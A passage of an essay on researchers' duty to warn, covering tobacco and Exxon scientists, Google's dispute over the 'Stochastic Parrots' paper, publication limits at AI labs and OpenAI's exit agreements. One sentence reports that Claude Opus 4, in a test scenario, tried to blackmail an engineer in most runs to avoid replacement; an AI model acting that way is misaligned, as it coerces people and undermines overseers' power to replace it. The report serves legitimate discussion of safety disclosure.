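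Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, co-wrote a proposal in 1981 to turn the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. Although the danger had shrunk by then, NIH's advisory committee eventually voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

### The same warning inside an AI company

A researcher at an AI developer would find it much harder to do what Berg did. His letter accused no laboratory, including his own at Stanford, because the hazard came from a technique that any good laboratory could use. If she reports that her company's safeguards often fail, she is describing a fault in a particular product, and her employer may lose customers or face an investigation as a result. Her position is closest to Berg's when the weakness affects every developer's models, because she can then describe it without singling out her own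 company.

AI developers also have a stronger financial incentive to avoid delays than NIH did. NIH did not need any particular experiment to succeed and lost little by refusing a grant. An AI developer pays the researcher's salary and earns its income from the models she wants to delay. Its investors could threaten to withdraw funding, much as NIH could, but they usually want the models released too.

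Peers are also a weaker check in AI than they were in biology. Biologists at other universities knew the methods, shared the materials and heard about experiments in advance. Researchers at rival AI companies may guess that a model has a problem, but they can't see the test results, and a company can sell a model without publishing how its safeguards performed. Unless an outside evaluator has access, the situation is like the one at the UCSF laboratory in February 1977, when only insiders knew that someone had broken a rule.

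Berg could also ask every laboratory to stop at the same time, so that none that agreed would fall behind. An employee acting alone can't assure her company that its competitors would stop too. Staff at several AI developers might be able to arrange a joint pause, as long as each was free to tell the others what she had seen.

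## Tobacco and oil company scientists

The biologists of 1974 could publish their doubts partly because no company yet sold anything made with recombinant DNA. Scientists at tobacco and oil companies studied the dangers of products whose sales paid their salaries. Their employers owned the results, and in both industries the public learned of them many years after the companies did.

### Rats that worked for nicotine

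Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, hired the psychologist Victor DeNoble in April 1980 to set up an animal laboratory in Richmond, Virginia. DeNoble later testified in a federal lawsuit against the industry that the company wanted a nicotine substitute that would have the same effect on the brain without straining the heart (*Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*). He took the job because he thought he could help make cigarettes safer.

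DeNoble and his colleague Paul Mele tested whether rats found nicotine rewarding. They connected a pump to a rat's vein and put the rat in a chamber with two levers, one that delivered a dose of nicotine and one that did nothing. If the rat kept pressing the nicotine lever more often than the other, nicotine was a reinforcer, meaning something an animal will work to get.

At least three earlier studies had tested whether rats would work for nicotine, but they had used food to encourage the animals, so it was hard to tell what the rats were working for. DeNoble's group used about 18 rats, left out the food, and delivered each dose in three or four seconds instead of eleven to thirteen. The rats pressed more and more for nicotine, and pressed even more often when the researchers cut the dose. Rats that also received a drug blocking nicotine's effects in the brain did not take nicotine, but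 those given a drug blocking its effects only in the rest of the body carried on, so they were evidently working for what nicotine did to the brain.

Rats would not work as hard for nicotine as for cocaine, which made nicotine a weak reinforcer. Alcohol is also a weak reinforcer in rats, so this result offers limited reassurance. But DeNoble never claimed that the experiment proved nicotine addictive, and he wrote memos telling executives that it did not. Deseret News' *Firm forced withdrawal of '83 study on nicotine* overstated the result by reporting that the researchers had concluded nicotine was addictive.

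When the laboratory's researchers stopped giving rats nicotine, the animals' behaviour did not change, which suggested that they were not physically dependent on it. DeNoble recalled that this was the only study his managers encouraged him to publish. He also found that nicotine combined with acetaldehyde, another chemical in smoke, was more rewarding than their separate effects would predict. Executives in New York asked which ratio worked best. A colleague then found that the amounts of the two chemicals in each brand predicted its sales with more than 80% accuracy. Philip Morris gave acetaldehyde a code name and kept this work secret, though DeNoble did not know whether the company ever changed a cigarette because of it.

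### The withdrawn paper and the closed laboratory

For the first two years, DeNoble could not discuss his experiments with colleagues outside the project, and staff brought the rats in at night or early in the morning. He reported regularly to his supervisors, and in late 1982 he presented the work at the New York headquarters. Ross Millhiser, a senior executive, asked the only question, which was why he should risk "a billion dollar industry on rats pressing a lever".

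The company approved the nicotine paper in January 1983, and the journal *Psychopharmacology* accepted it for publication in September. In July, DeNoble's managers told him to withdraw it. By then, company lawyers were copying the laboratory's documents because the industry expected lawsuits. That November, the company's president came to watch the rats and asked whether their behavior meant nicotine was addicting. A lawyer who had come with him told DeNoble not to answer.

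On 5 April 1984 a manager congratulated DeNoble on his work, then told him to switch off the equipment and kill the animals. The reason given was that the research conflicted with the industry's position in litigation. When DeNoble returned the following week to open a safe, the cages and data were gone. The company offered him a much lesser job, a cash settlement, or his salary while he looked for work elsewhere. He chose the salary and started a new job that September.

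DeNoble had signed a confidentiality agreement with no end date. In 1985 he asked permission to publish, and Philip Morris refused. The next year he and Mele presented results at two conferences anyway and sent two papers to *Psychopharmacology*. A company lawyer wrote to DeNoble in April and again in September, warning in the second letter that any further breach "will result in action being taken". By then one paper, on where nicotine acts in the brain, had gone to press. DeNoble withdrew the other, on rats pressing levers, for the second time, and the journal did not publish the study until 2006.

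DeNoble explained that companies often withhold research to protect a product or a patent, but that Philip Morris was withholding this research because it disliked the result. This distinction is a good test of what a confidentiality agreement should cover, but DeNoble could have applied it sooner. While still at Philip Morris, he had written reviews of outside reports that called nicotine addictive. His supervisors asked him to write as an academic with no inside information, so that the company could respond in public without revealing its own research. Under Michael Davis's theory, which bases the duty to disclose on complicity, DeNoble probably had a duty to speak before the company closed the laboratory.

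It is less clear whom he should have told. No regulator had real authority over cigarettes until Congress gave it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2009. But Congressman Henry Waxman held his first hearing on tobacco and health in 1982, according to the Levin Center (2022), an institute that studies congressional oversight. Approaching Waxman's staff privately would have been worth trying, even though Philip Morris might have called it another breach and DeNoble no longer had his data.

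### The hearings of 1994

FDA investigators contacted DeNoble in about February 1994, and he told them he was bound by a secrecy agreement. On 25 March, the agency's commissioner, David Kessler, revealed the study's existence to Waxman's subcommittee. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that Philip Morris denied that its research had found nicotine addictive or that it had suppressed the results.

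Three weeks later the heads of seven tobacco companies testified under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Frontline's *Nicotine and Tobacco* reproduces Philip Morris president William Campbell's defence. He said that DeNoble had published two other papers and five abstracts, that DeNoble's manuscript did not call nicotine addictive, and that government-supported research had shown by 1981 that nicotine was a reinforcer.

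Campbell was right that the manuscript did not call nicotine addictive. But if the finding was already well known, it is hard to see why the company needed to stop the paper twice. Experts told Deseret News that it would have been the first and best of its kind. The paper also mattered because a tobacco company could not easily dismiss evidence from its own laboratory.

Campbell also pointed out that Jack Henningfield, a government expert on addiction, had cited the unpublished manuscript in 1984. DeNoble had sent Henningfield a draft because they had known each other as young researchers and scientists routinely ask colleagues for comments. So a copy existed outside the company before the laboratory closed.

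DeNoble and Mele testified before Waxman's subcommittee on 28 April. SourceWatch's *Victor J. DeNoble*, which draws on his own biographical sketch, credits Congress with releasing him from his confidentiality agreement. But only Philip Morris could formally release him, and it did so under pressure from the subcommittee. The Los Angeles Times (1994) suggested that the episode might have remained secret if Waxman had not heard about it.

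### Jeffrey Wigand and Brown & Williamson

Jeffrey Wigand, a biochemist, had a better view of how executives made decisions. He became head of research at Brown & Williamson, the third-largest American tobacco company, in January 1989, on more than $300,000 a year. He made his accusations in an interview with the CBS television programme *60 Minutes*. Lautenberg (1996), in *Open Tobacco Hearings Are Needed*, put the transcript into the record of the Senate, where he represented New Jersey. Wigand said that:

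- Executives privately described their business as delivering nicotine, and the company used ammonia compounds to make the lungs absorb it faster.
- A company lawyer had rewritten the minutes of a scientific meeting to remove discussion of a safer cigarette.
- Thomas Sandefur, then the company's president, ended talk of a safer cigarette because it would imply that every other product was unsafe.
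- The company kept a flavouring called coumarin in its pipe tobacco after researchers had linked it to cancer, because removing it would hurt sales.

Lawyers for Sandefur and Brown & Williamson said Wigand's accounts of his conversations with Sandefur were false. The lawyer whom Wigand accused of altering the minutes denied it in testimony. The company said it had since removed the coumarin, which it insisted had never endangered smokers.

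Wigand had raised some of this internally, telling Sandefur in a memo that he could not in good conscience go on using coumarin. But he had accepted the earlier decision on safer cigarettes, and admitted that he "took the money" and did his job because he had a family to support. Sandefur fired him in March 1993, citing poor performance.

Some months later the company sued him for discussing his severance terms and stopped his severance pay and his family's health benefits. One of his daughters needed expensive daily care. The company restored the benefits only after he signed a stricter, lifelong confidentiality agreement. The physicist Percy Bridgman had objected when the Navy asked him for a new oath of secrecy after his work was done. His objection applies with far more force here, because a promise that someone makes to get his child's medical care back has very little moral weight.

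In the spring of 1994, investigators from Congress and the FDA contacted Wigand. He notified Brown & Williamson and then spoke to the investigators. In April an anonymous caller, whom he never identified, twice threatened his children, and he began carrying a gun.

Wigand recorded the *60 Minutes* interview in August 1995, but CBS did not broadcast it. The network feared that Brown & Williamson would sue it for billions of dollars for interfering with his confidentiality agreement, which CBS had never signed. ABC had just settled a $10 billion lawsuit from Philip Morris over a report on nicotine, although Lautenberg thought that interviews and company documents supported the report.

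### What gave his evidence effect

The lawsuits against the industry gave Wigand another way to speak. Mississippi was suing the tobacco companies for the cost of treating sick smokers, and in November 1995 he gave sworn evidence in the case. A confidentiality agreement does not normally excuse a witness from answering questions in court. Brown & Williamson had won a Kentucky court order barring him from speaking further, but the *Wall Street Journal* obtained his confidential testimony and published it in January 1996. CBS then broadcast the interview on 4 February.

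Brown & Williamson had also hired investigators, who produced a 500-page file on Wigand's private life. The *Journal* checked the file and found that many of the serious allegations rested on scanty or contradictory evidence and that some were demonstrably untrue. The company's lawyer stood by the file and noted that CBS had paid Wigand $12,000 to consult on another tobacco company's documents. CBS had also agreed to cover him against Brown & Williamson's lawsuit, because a leak had exposed him before he was ready. These were fair reasons to check his claims, but they did not show that he was lying. By then he was earning $30,000 as a schoolteacher, and his wife had filed for divorce.

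Documents supported Wigand's account, so people did not have to rely on his character. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson, had taken thousands of pages of the tobacco company's secret files. Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine, and his colleagues analysed them in a medical journal in the summer of 1995. Glantz concluded that Brown & Williamson and its parent company had known 30 years earlier that nicotine was addictive and that smoking caused cancer. The case makes Richard De George's requirement that a whistleblower have convincing documents look more reasonable, but it also shows how demanding the requirement is, since Williams had to take the files without permission.

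By February 1996 five states were suing. Mississippi and three others settled separately, and in November 1998 the largest cigarette companies agreed to pay the remaining 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to accept limits on their marketing. Brown & Williamson had dropped its case against Wigand in 1997, during settlement talks. Nobody can say how much of the settlement money was due to him, because the states also had the documents and DeNoble's testimony. But the lawsuits turned what he knew into evidence that the companies had to answer, at a time when Congress had stopped making them answer. By July 1995 Waxman could no longer call Philip Morris witnesses before an investigative committee, as he explained in the Congressional Record (1995), so he read extracts from the company's secret nicotine research aloud in the House.

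### What Exxon's scientists predicted

Exxon's scientists were in a different position, because they published much of what they knew. In July 1977 one of them, James Black, briefed the company's management committee on how carbon dioxide from fossil fuels could warm the planet. Exxon then built its own research programme. In 1982 it sent managers across the firm a briefing on the greenhouse effect, marked proprietary, that included a graph of expected warming.

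Journalists uncovered memos of this kind in 2015. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes measured how accurate the company's predictions had been. They found 16 temperature projections from 1977 to 2003 in 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications. Company scientists produced 12 of these with models they built or ran themselves, usually with academic colleagues. The other four came from outside research reproduced in company documents.

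The researchers compared each projection with the temperatures that followed and counted it as accurate if the difference was within the statistical uncertainty. A projection can fail this test because people burned more or less fuel than expected, even if it was right about the climate. So the researchers also compared projected and observed warming per unit of extra heat trapped by greenhouse gases. They calculated the extra heat from carbon dioxide as 5.35 × ln(C/C₀) watts per square metre, where C₀ is the starting concentration and C the later one. Doubling the concentration adds about 3.7 watts per square metre.

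On the simple comparison, 10 of the 16 projections (63%) were accurate, and on the adjusted one, 12 (75%) were. Some graphs contained several projections for different levels of emissions. When the researchers counted each graph or table once, 10 of 12 (83%) were accurate on the simple comparison and 9 of 12 (75%) on the adjusted one. Their headline range of 63 to 83% runs from the lowest of these four results to the highest.

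They also gave each projection a skill score, where 100% is a perfect forecast and 0% is no better than assuming temperatures would not change. Exxon's own models averaged 72 to 75%, while independent projections from the same decades averaged 69%. The company's scientists expected an average of 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C in the independent projections.

The forecasts are few, and seven of the 16 came from a single model, so they are not 16 separate tests. Supran and Oreskes also disclose that they had given expert help in some lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns urging investors to sell oil shares. But the documents are public, and anyone can repeat the comparison. The main conclusion, that Exxon knew roughly as much as academic and government scientists, seems well supported.

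### What the company told the public

A 1988 Exxon memo proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty" in climate science. In 2000 Lee Raymond, chief executive of the merged company ExxonMobil, wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions. His successor, Rex Tillerson, called climate models "not competent" in 2013. The company's own scientists had reported uncertainty of about 21% around their average projection, close to the 16% that independent researchers reported. Supran and colleagues found no point at which Exxon's scientists suggested that human-caused warming might not happen.

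ExxonMobil rejects the accusation. When the study came out, a spokesman said that people who claimed "Exxon knew" had reached the wrong conclusion. It can also cite a 2019 ruling by a New York judge that the state had not proved the company misled investors. But that case was about how the company described the future costs of climate regulation, and the judge said he was not absolving it of responsibility for contributing to climate change.

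Exxon's better defence is that it published its projections. The most accurate one appeared in a 1985 volume from the US Department of Energy, so the company was hardly hiding it from the government. In the Potsdam Institute's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), Supran called his study "the nail-in-the-coffin" of the company's claim of innocence, which is a slight overstatement. The study shows that the company's statements contradicted its research, but it cannot show what Raymond himself had read or believed.

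### Whether publication was enough

Publishing their research fulfilled most of the scientists' duty to warn about global warming itself, because other researchers could check the work and officials could use it. Someone who has publicly documented a danger does not have to repeat the warning to every newspaper when many others in the field are saying the same thing.

But readers could not learn from the papers that executives had received the same findings in private briefings. Few people who saw the company's advertisements would have looked up a technical chapter from 1985. Once ExxonMobil began telling the public that such predictions were unreliable, its scientists knew that the company's own research contradicted the claim, and the public did not. They could have asked the company to correct its statements and, if it refused, written a short public letter citing their published results.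 I would not expect each of them to hand over confidential memos.

Such a letter would have revealed no secrets, though its writer might have lost a job over it. The duty would be clearest for staff who were still publishing projections while the company disparaged those projections, as some were in 1997 and 2003. Those who had retired by 2000 had less to lose, but they may not have known what current executives were hearing.

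### How long the silence lasted

The danger and the company's knowledge of it reached the public at different times.

| What the company knew | When it knew | When outsiders had shown it | When the public learned the company knew | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philip Morris: rats will work for nicotine | By January 1982 | 1981 | 1994 | 12 years |
| Brown & Williamson: nicotine is addictive | Mid-1960s | 1988, in a report by the Surgeon General, the government's chief public health adviser | 1995 | About 30 years |
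| Exxon: fossil fuels will warm the planet | 1977 | By 1977 | 2015 | 38 years |

The dates for outsiders are approximate because scientific opinion shifts gradually. They suggest that company secrecy did more to protect the companies' public denials than to hide the basic science. The denials still did damage, because a smoker who heard both the Surgeon General and a tobacco executive might reasonably have thought that experts disagreed. She would have thought otherwise if she had known what the executive's own laboratory had found. Philip Morris did not publicly accept that smoking was addictive until October 1999.

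DeNoble and Wigand both had serious moral objections, but they talked to the government only after investigators called them. Journalists obtained the Exxon memos decades after scientists wrote them. The sense of duty seems to have had the most effect when someone with authority was already asking questions, and much less when a scientist had to find the right person and approach them first.

### Why AI is a harder case to judge

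AI developers do not deny danger the way tobacco companies did. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Developers also publish reports on the risks of their models. A researcher who tells the press that AI could be dangerous may only be repeating what her chief executive has already said.

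General warnings can still leave out what people need to know about a particular product. An executive can sincerely say that AI might cause a catastrophe without mentioning that the safeguards on next week's model failed 40 of 100 tests. The Exxon scientists' papers similarly described the danger but not what the company was doing with the information. AI companies that review papers before publication can make this problem worse by approving research on general risks and withholding results about their own models.

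The dangers of AI are also more disputed. By the time DeNoble testified, doctors had decades of evidence on how many people smoking killed, and the climate forecasts have since proved roughly right. Nobody has comparable evidence about the worst harms feared from AI. A company that delays a paper about these harms may be hiding an inconvenient result, or it may believe the result is wrong. An outsider will struggle to tell which, and so might the researcher. She therefore has reason to report the test and its result precisely, and to be careful about accusing her managers of a cover-up.

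Delays also matter more in AI. Cigarettes in 1994 were still much like the ones DeNoble had studied, so his testimony was useful even after 12 years. A developer may replace an AI model within a year, and a later warning about that model's safeguards is mostly of historical interest. Outsiders are also less likely to discover the problem independently. University laboratories could give nicotine to rats or simulate the climate, but they cannot test a model that a company has not released.

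## Google's ethical AI team and company control of publication

Scientists usually warn people by publishing. University researchers can submit a paper to a conference without asking permission, but Google's researchers need the company's approval for every paper. Google can therefore read a paper criticizing its technology before outsiders do and block its publication, as it tried to do in late 2020.

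Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, a dozen people paid to study the harm AI might do. Gebru was known for a 2018 study in which facial recognition misidentified dark-skinned women up to 35% of the time. In 2020 she, Mitchell and three Google colleagues wrote a paper with two people from outside the company, including Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington.

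The paper was about large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to produce text of their own. ChatGPT did not exist yet, but Google already used a language model called BERT in its search engine. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), based on a leaked draft, describes four risks that worried the authors:

- Training uses a lot of electricity. A 2019 study estimated that one elaborate way of developing a model would emit 284 metric tons of carbon dioxide, about as much as five American cars in their lifetimes. (Training BERT once emitted well under one ton.)
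- Text from the internet contains racist and sexist language and under-represents people who are rarely online. There is too much of it for anyone to check.
- Companies make money from models that imitate language well, so less effort goes into models that might understand it.
- People can mistake fluent text for reliable text. In 2017 Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and he ended up under arrest.

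In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues recommended that developers weigh these costs before building a model, document their training data, and look for alternatives to ever larger models.

The draft contained no secret information. It cited 128 works, and UW News' *Large computer language models carry environmental, social risks* (2021) describes the paper as a review of existing literature. Any competent outsider could check its argument, as they could with David Parnas's essays on missile defence.

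### The order to withdraw the paper

Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that authors had to allow two weeks for review, but that this paper was shared one day before the conference deadline and submitted without waiting for reviewers' comments. He said reviewers then found that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints his email and one from Gebru, who gives a quite different account. She wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and that for two months they had only asked her for updates. She said she had also sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment.

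A week before Thanksgiving, vice president Megan Kacholia told the team to withdraw the paper by 27 November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity* (2020), Google would also have accepted a version without its employees' names. When Gebru asked why, she learned that her manager could read her a confidential document but that she could not know who had written it. She spent Thanksgiving writing a six-page reply. Gebru told MIT Technology Review (2020) that Kacholia responded by asking her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or removed the names.

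Gebru then said she would take her name off the paper if Google was open with her about the review, according to Vice. Dean wrote that she wanted to know everyone he and Kacholia had consulted and exactly what they had said. If Google did not meet her conditions, she would agree a date to leave. She also emailed an internal group for women and their allies, complaining about the handling of the paper and telling colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because they achieved nothing.

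On 2 December, while she was on holiday, Google refused her conditions and accepted her "resignation". It ended her employment that day because, according to the message quoted in Langley's *One of Google's leading AI researchers says she's been fired in retaliation*, parts of the group email were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

Gebru says that Google fired her, while Google says that she resigned. She had threatened to resign and proposed negotiating a date, but Google chose the date itself and gave her conduct as the reason, so "dismissal" seems more accurate. It is less clear why Google dismissed her, because the email was about diversity as well as the paper, and Gebru herself did not think the outcome was "just about this paper".

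Google fired Mitchell on 19 February 2021, after an investigation. Engadget's *Google has fired another AI ethics leader* (2021) reports that she lost access to her accounts for weeks during the investigation. In a statement printed in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), the company accused her of taking confidential business documents and other employees' private data. A company has good reason to forbid that, and outsiders can't judge the case without knowing which files she took. But if she was collecting evidence of how Google had treated Gebru, she was gathering the kind of documents that Richard De George's theory requires.

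### Whether Google's objections were editorial

Dean's complaint about the deadline is reasonable if his dates are right, though some people, including a former Google public relations manager, doubted his account. But the conference was not until March, so the authors had time to revise. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. The draft also mentioned some of the work on efficiency and bias, and argued that this work did not go far enough. An editor who thinks a paper has overlooked something normally tells the authors what to add, but when Gebru asked what to change, she got the same order again.

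In its defence, Google was willing to let the outside authors publish without its employees' names, and an employer can fairly refuse to put its name to work it considers poor. But the names were also useful to readers, because they showed that people Google had hired to look for problems in AI had found some in a technology it was selling. The nicotine paper that Philip Morris withdrew mattered for a similar reason.

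The order failed. Bender, who had tenure, gave the draft to a journalist, and the authors presented the paper in March 2021. Bender (2021), in *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, credits seven contributors, but the published paper lists four, including one under the thinly disguised name "Shmargaret Shmitchell". By mid-December more than 2,600 Google employees had signed a protest against Gebru's dismissal. Eidelson and Bergen (2020), in *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher*, reported that some of the company's AI researchers also demanded that Kacholia no longer manage them. Dean later said he was sorry for how he had handled Gebru's exit, according to NDTV, and Google promised to adjust its research policies.

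### The review of "sensitive topics"

Three weeks after Gebru left, Reuters reported that Google had tightened its review of papers that year. The story, which Business Recorder carried as *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020), drew on internal documents and interviews with researchers. Google now asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before taking up certain topics, including face analysis, the oil industry, China, religion, self-driving vehicles, and bias in Google's own services. Reuters could not establish whether Gebru's paper had gone through this review.

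Reuters described three papers that changed under review, and some changes were more serious than others. One paper showed that language models could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training data, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. The authors removed a discussion of the laws this might break, but kept the finding. That seems acceptable, because any lawyer who read the paper could work out the legal risk. In another paper, a reference to mistakes by Google Translate was toned down, so readers learned less about a product they might rely on.

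The third paper was about systems that recommend videos and other content. A senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they should not hide from the real challenges. The draft had expressed concern that such systems could promote disinformation and unfair results. The final version instead noted that they could promote accurate information and fairness.

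Google declined to comment on the story. Dean had said that its researchers published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year, so the company was not suppressing the subject altogether. But it could still have removed the most awkward sentences from a few of those papers.

### Newer restrictions at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the newspaper spoke to seven current and former scientists, who said the aim was to protect the company's lead. Some papers had to wait up to six months, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, and others could not be published at all, including some with sensitive information about Google's Gemini models.

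The rule has an understandable commercial motive. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. A DeepMind researcher quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* could not imagine the company releasing that paper now. Keeping such a method secret may slow science, but it does not usually hide a danger. The rule is more worrying when it covers a weakness in a version of Gemini that people are already using.

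Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, left the company in September 2025. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which relays reporting by WIRED, he told colleagues in a farewell message that his team was torn between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. Anonymous sources said OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish work on job losses and preferred positive results, such as a report that its AI saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

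OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that they should still talk about hard subjects, but that OpenAI was "not just a research institution" and people expected it to take responsibility for outcomes. That can mean offering solutions along with bad news or withholding the bad news. In eWeek's summary, WIRED's sources did not identify a particular paper that OpenAI had blocked, so the evidence is weaker than in Gebru's case. But Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, also said when he left in October 2024 that it had become hard to publish on all the topics important to him.

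### What the companies publish about their own models

Developers do publish some unfavourable results. When they release a model, they usually issue a safety report, often called a system card or model card, that describes how they tested it and what went wrong. Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 disclosed that the model tried to blackmail an engineer in 84% of runs of an invented scenario in which it learned that a newer model would replace it.

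But the company also decides when the report appears and how much it contains. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without one. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but it had still not appeared a week later. When Google published it in mid-April, an AI governance expert called it "meager", according to Fortune's *DeepMind Technologies*. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the activist group PauseAI, accusing the company of breaking its safety commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). OpenAI's report on Deep Research, a tool for long research tasks, was also weeks late. Until these reports came out, users had to rely on the companies' assurances that the tests had gone well.

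A safety report can still be a better route for a researcher than a paper, because it covers the model she is worried about and her employer has usually promised to publish one. If the researcher in the electricity-network example sees the failure rate she found in the report before release, she has little left to disclose. If the report says only that the company tested the safeguards thoroughly, she should ask for the figure to be included. She can't rely on this route alone, because the executives who disagree with her about the risk may also have final approval of the text.

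### When a refusal hides a danger

Companies have many ordinary reasons to turn down a paper. It may contain a valuable method, be badly done, or help attackers defeat a safeguard that nobody has fixed yet. A company can also give any of these reasons insincerely.

If Google would have approved a paper that praised large language models but left out the same references, its real objection was to the conclusion. The request for a positive tone was clearly about the conclusion, since companies rarely ask their researchers to make a favorable paper more negative.

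OpenAI could reply that a forecast of job losses deserves extra care because a mistaken one could frighten people needlessly. An overly optimistic forecast also carries a risk, because it could leave a government unprepared. A company can also gain from publishing alarming results. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to win favourable regulation. Readers need to know whether a company holds alarming and reassuring findings to the same standard.

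It also matters whether the people at risk can learn of the danger some other way. Google treated the authors badly, but its refusal would have hidden little, because the paper drew on published work and Bender could speak freely. A refusal does more harm when only the company has the evidence, such as results from an unreleased model or records of how customers use a product.

### What a refused researcher still owes

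A researcher who has only summarised published evidence has little further duty to disclose once her company refuses to approve the paper, particularly if outside co-authors can publish it. Gebru had met that duty by the time she lost her job.

If a paper contains the only evidence of a serious danger, the company's refusal to allow publication does not release the researcher from her duty to warn someone able to act. Publishing is only one way to do that, and it would often be too slow. "Stochastic Parrots" was presented more than three months after Google ordered its withdrawal, and a model can go on sale in days. She should ask for the reason in writing and offer a version without trade secrets or instructions for attackers. If the company refuses that too, she has good grounds to take the result to an outside evaluator or a regulator, having already raised the problem with the managers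 who read and rejected her paper.

Heavy editing can put a researcher in a worse position than a refusal to publish. If company reviewers change her paper until it reassures readers about a danger she believes is real, she helps mislead those readers by leaving her name on it. She can avoid this by taking her name off, but that doesn't warn anyone about the danger.

Resigning has a similar limit. Cunningham's message gave outsiders a reason to be more sceptical of OpenAI's economic research, but it did not describe the missing findings, and outsiders learned of it only through WIRED's sources. He now works for the outside evaluator METR, according to METR's *Tom Cunningham*. How much a researcher can reveal after leaving also depends on any agreements she signed, and such agreements became the subject of a public dispute at OpenAI in 2024.

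## OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn" letter, 2024

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI risked losing most of what they had earned there unless they promised never to criticise the company. Few outsiders knew, because the promise was secret.

### What departing staff had to sign

Many start-ups pay their staff largely in company equity, which employees earn in stages. Once a portion has vested, the employee normally owns it outright, and the company can't take it back. But Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, reported that people leaving OpenAI could lose all their vested equity if they refused to sign an exit agreement, or if they signed it and later broke it. The agreement imposed lifelong confidentiality and non-disparagement terms, and prohibited former employees from even acknowledging that it existed.

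Five days later, Vox published a second article that drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. In one letter, OpenAI told departing staff that they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep their equity. In two cases, the papers expired after seven days. When one person asked for two more weeks to review them, an OpenAI representative replied that refusing to sign could affect the equity, and that "we're just doing things by the book". A California employment lawyer told Vox that the threat was "egregious and unusual".

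Most people signed. When one person refused and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead threatened to exclude him from future tender offers, the occasional events at which a private company lets staff sell their shares. He would still own the shares but might never be able to sell them, and OpenAI could still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

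The secrecy term helped to keep the arrangement going. Someone considering a job at OpenAI could not find out what she would have to sign when she left, because the people who knew had promised not to tell her. More than 500 people may have signed, according to an estimate cited in AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. (AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, is a non-profit that supports people who raise concerns at AI companies.)

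The exit agreements also left outsiders unable to tell a former employee with no complaints from one who had agreed to keep quiet, and they made any praise from former staff less credible. In May 2024 the two leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, left within days of each other. One of them, Jan Leike, at first wrote only "I resigned." Outsiders speculated about a secret and dangerous project.

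### Kokotajlo refuses

Daniel Kokotajlo spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, where he worked on forecasting. In April 2024 he announced on the web forum LessWrong that he had resigned because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. On 11 May he added in a comment that he had not signed the exit agreement, and that the equity he had given up was about 85% of his family's net worth. Press reports valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million, which would have left the family with roughly $300,000 to $350,000.

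He wrote that he wanted to "retain my ability to criticize the company in the future" but wasn't sure yet what he would say. The confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined still required him to keep OpenAI's secrets, whether or not he signed the exit agreement. The main thing the agreement would have added in his case was a ban on criticism.

Piper's first article appeared on 17 May. She later said that OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised for the threat to cancel equity and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the company had noticed it about a month earlier.

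The leaked documents made this hard to accept. Kwon had signed the letter with the 60-day deadline. Altman had signed the founding papers, dated 10 April 2023, of the company that held staff equity. Those papers let OpenAI cut the vested equity of anyone it fired to zero and choose who could sell. A chief executive may sign a long legal document without reading every clause, so signing them does not prove that Altman lied. In a 2025 court filing described by Fortune (2025), former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov said that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew of OpenAI's practices and how far he was involved in them. Markov by then worked for Anthropic, a competitor, but he made the statement in a formal declaration to a court.

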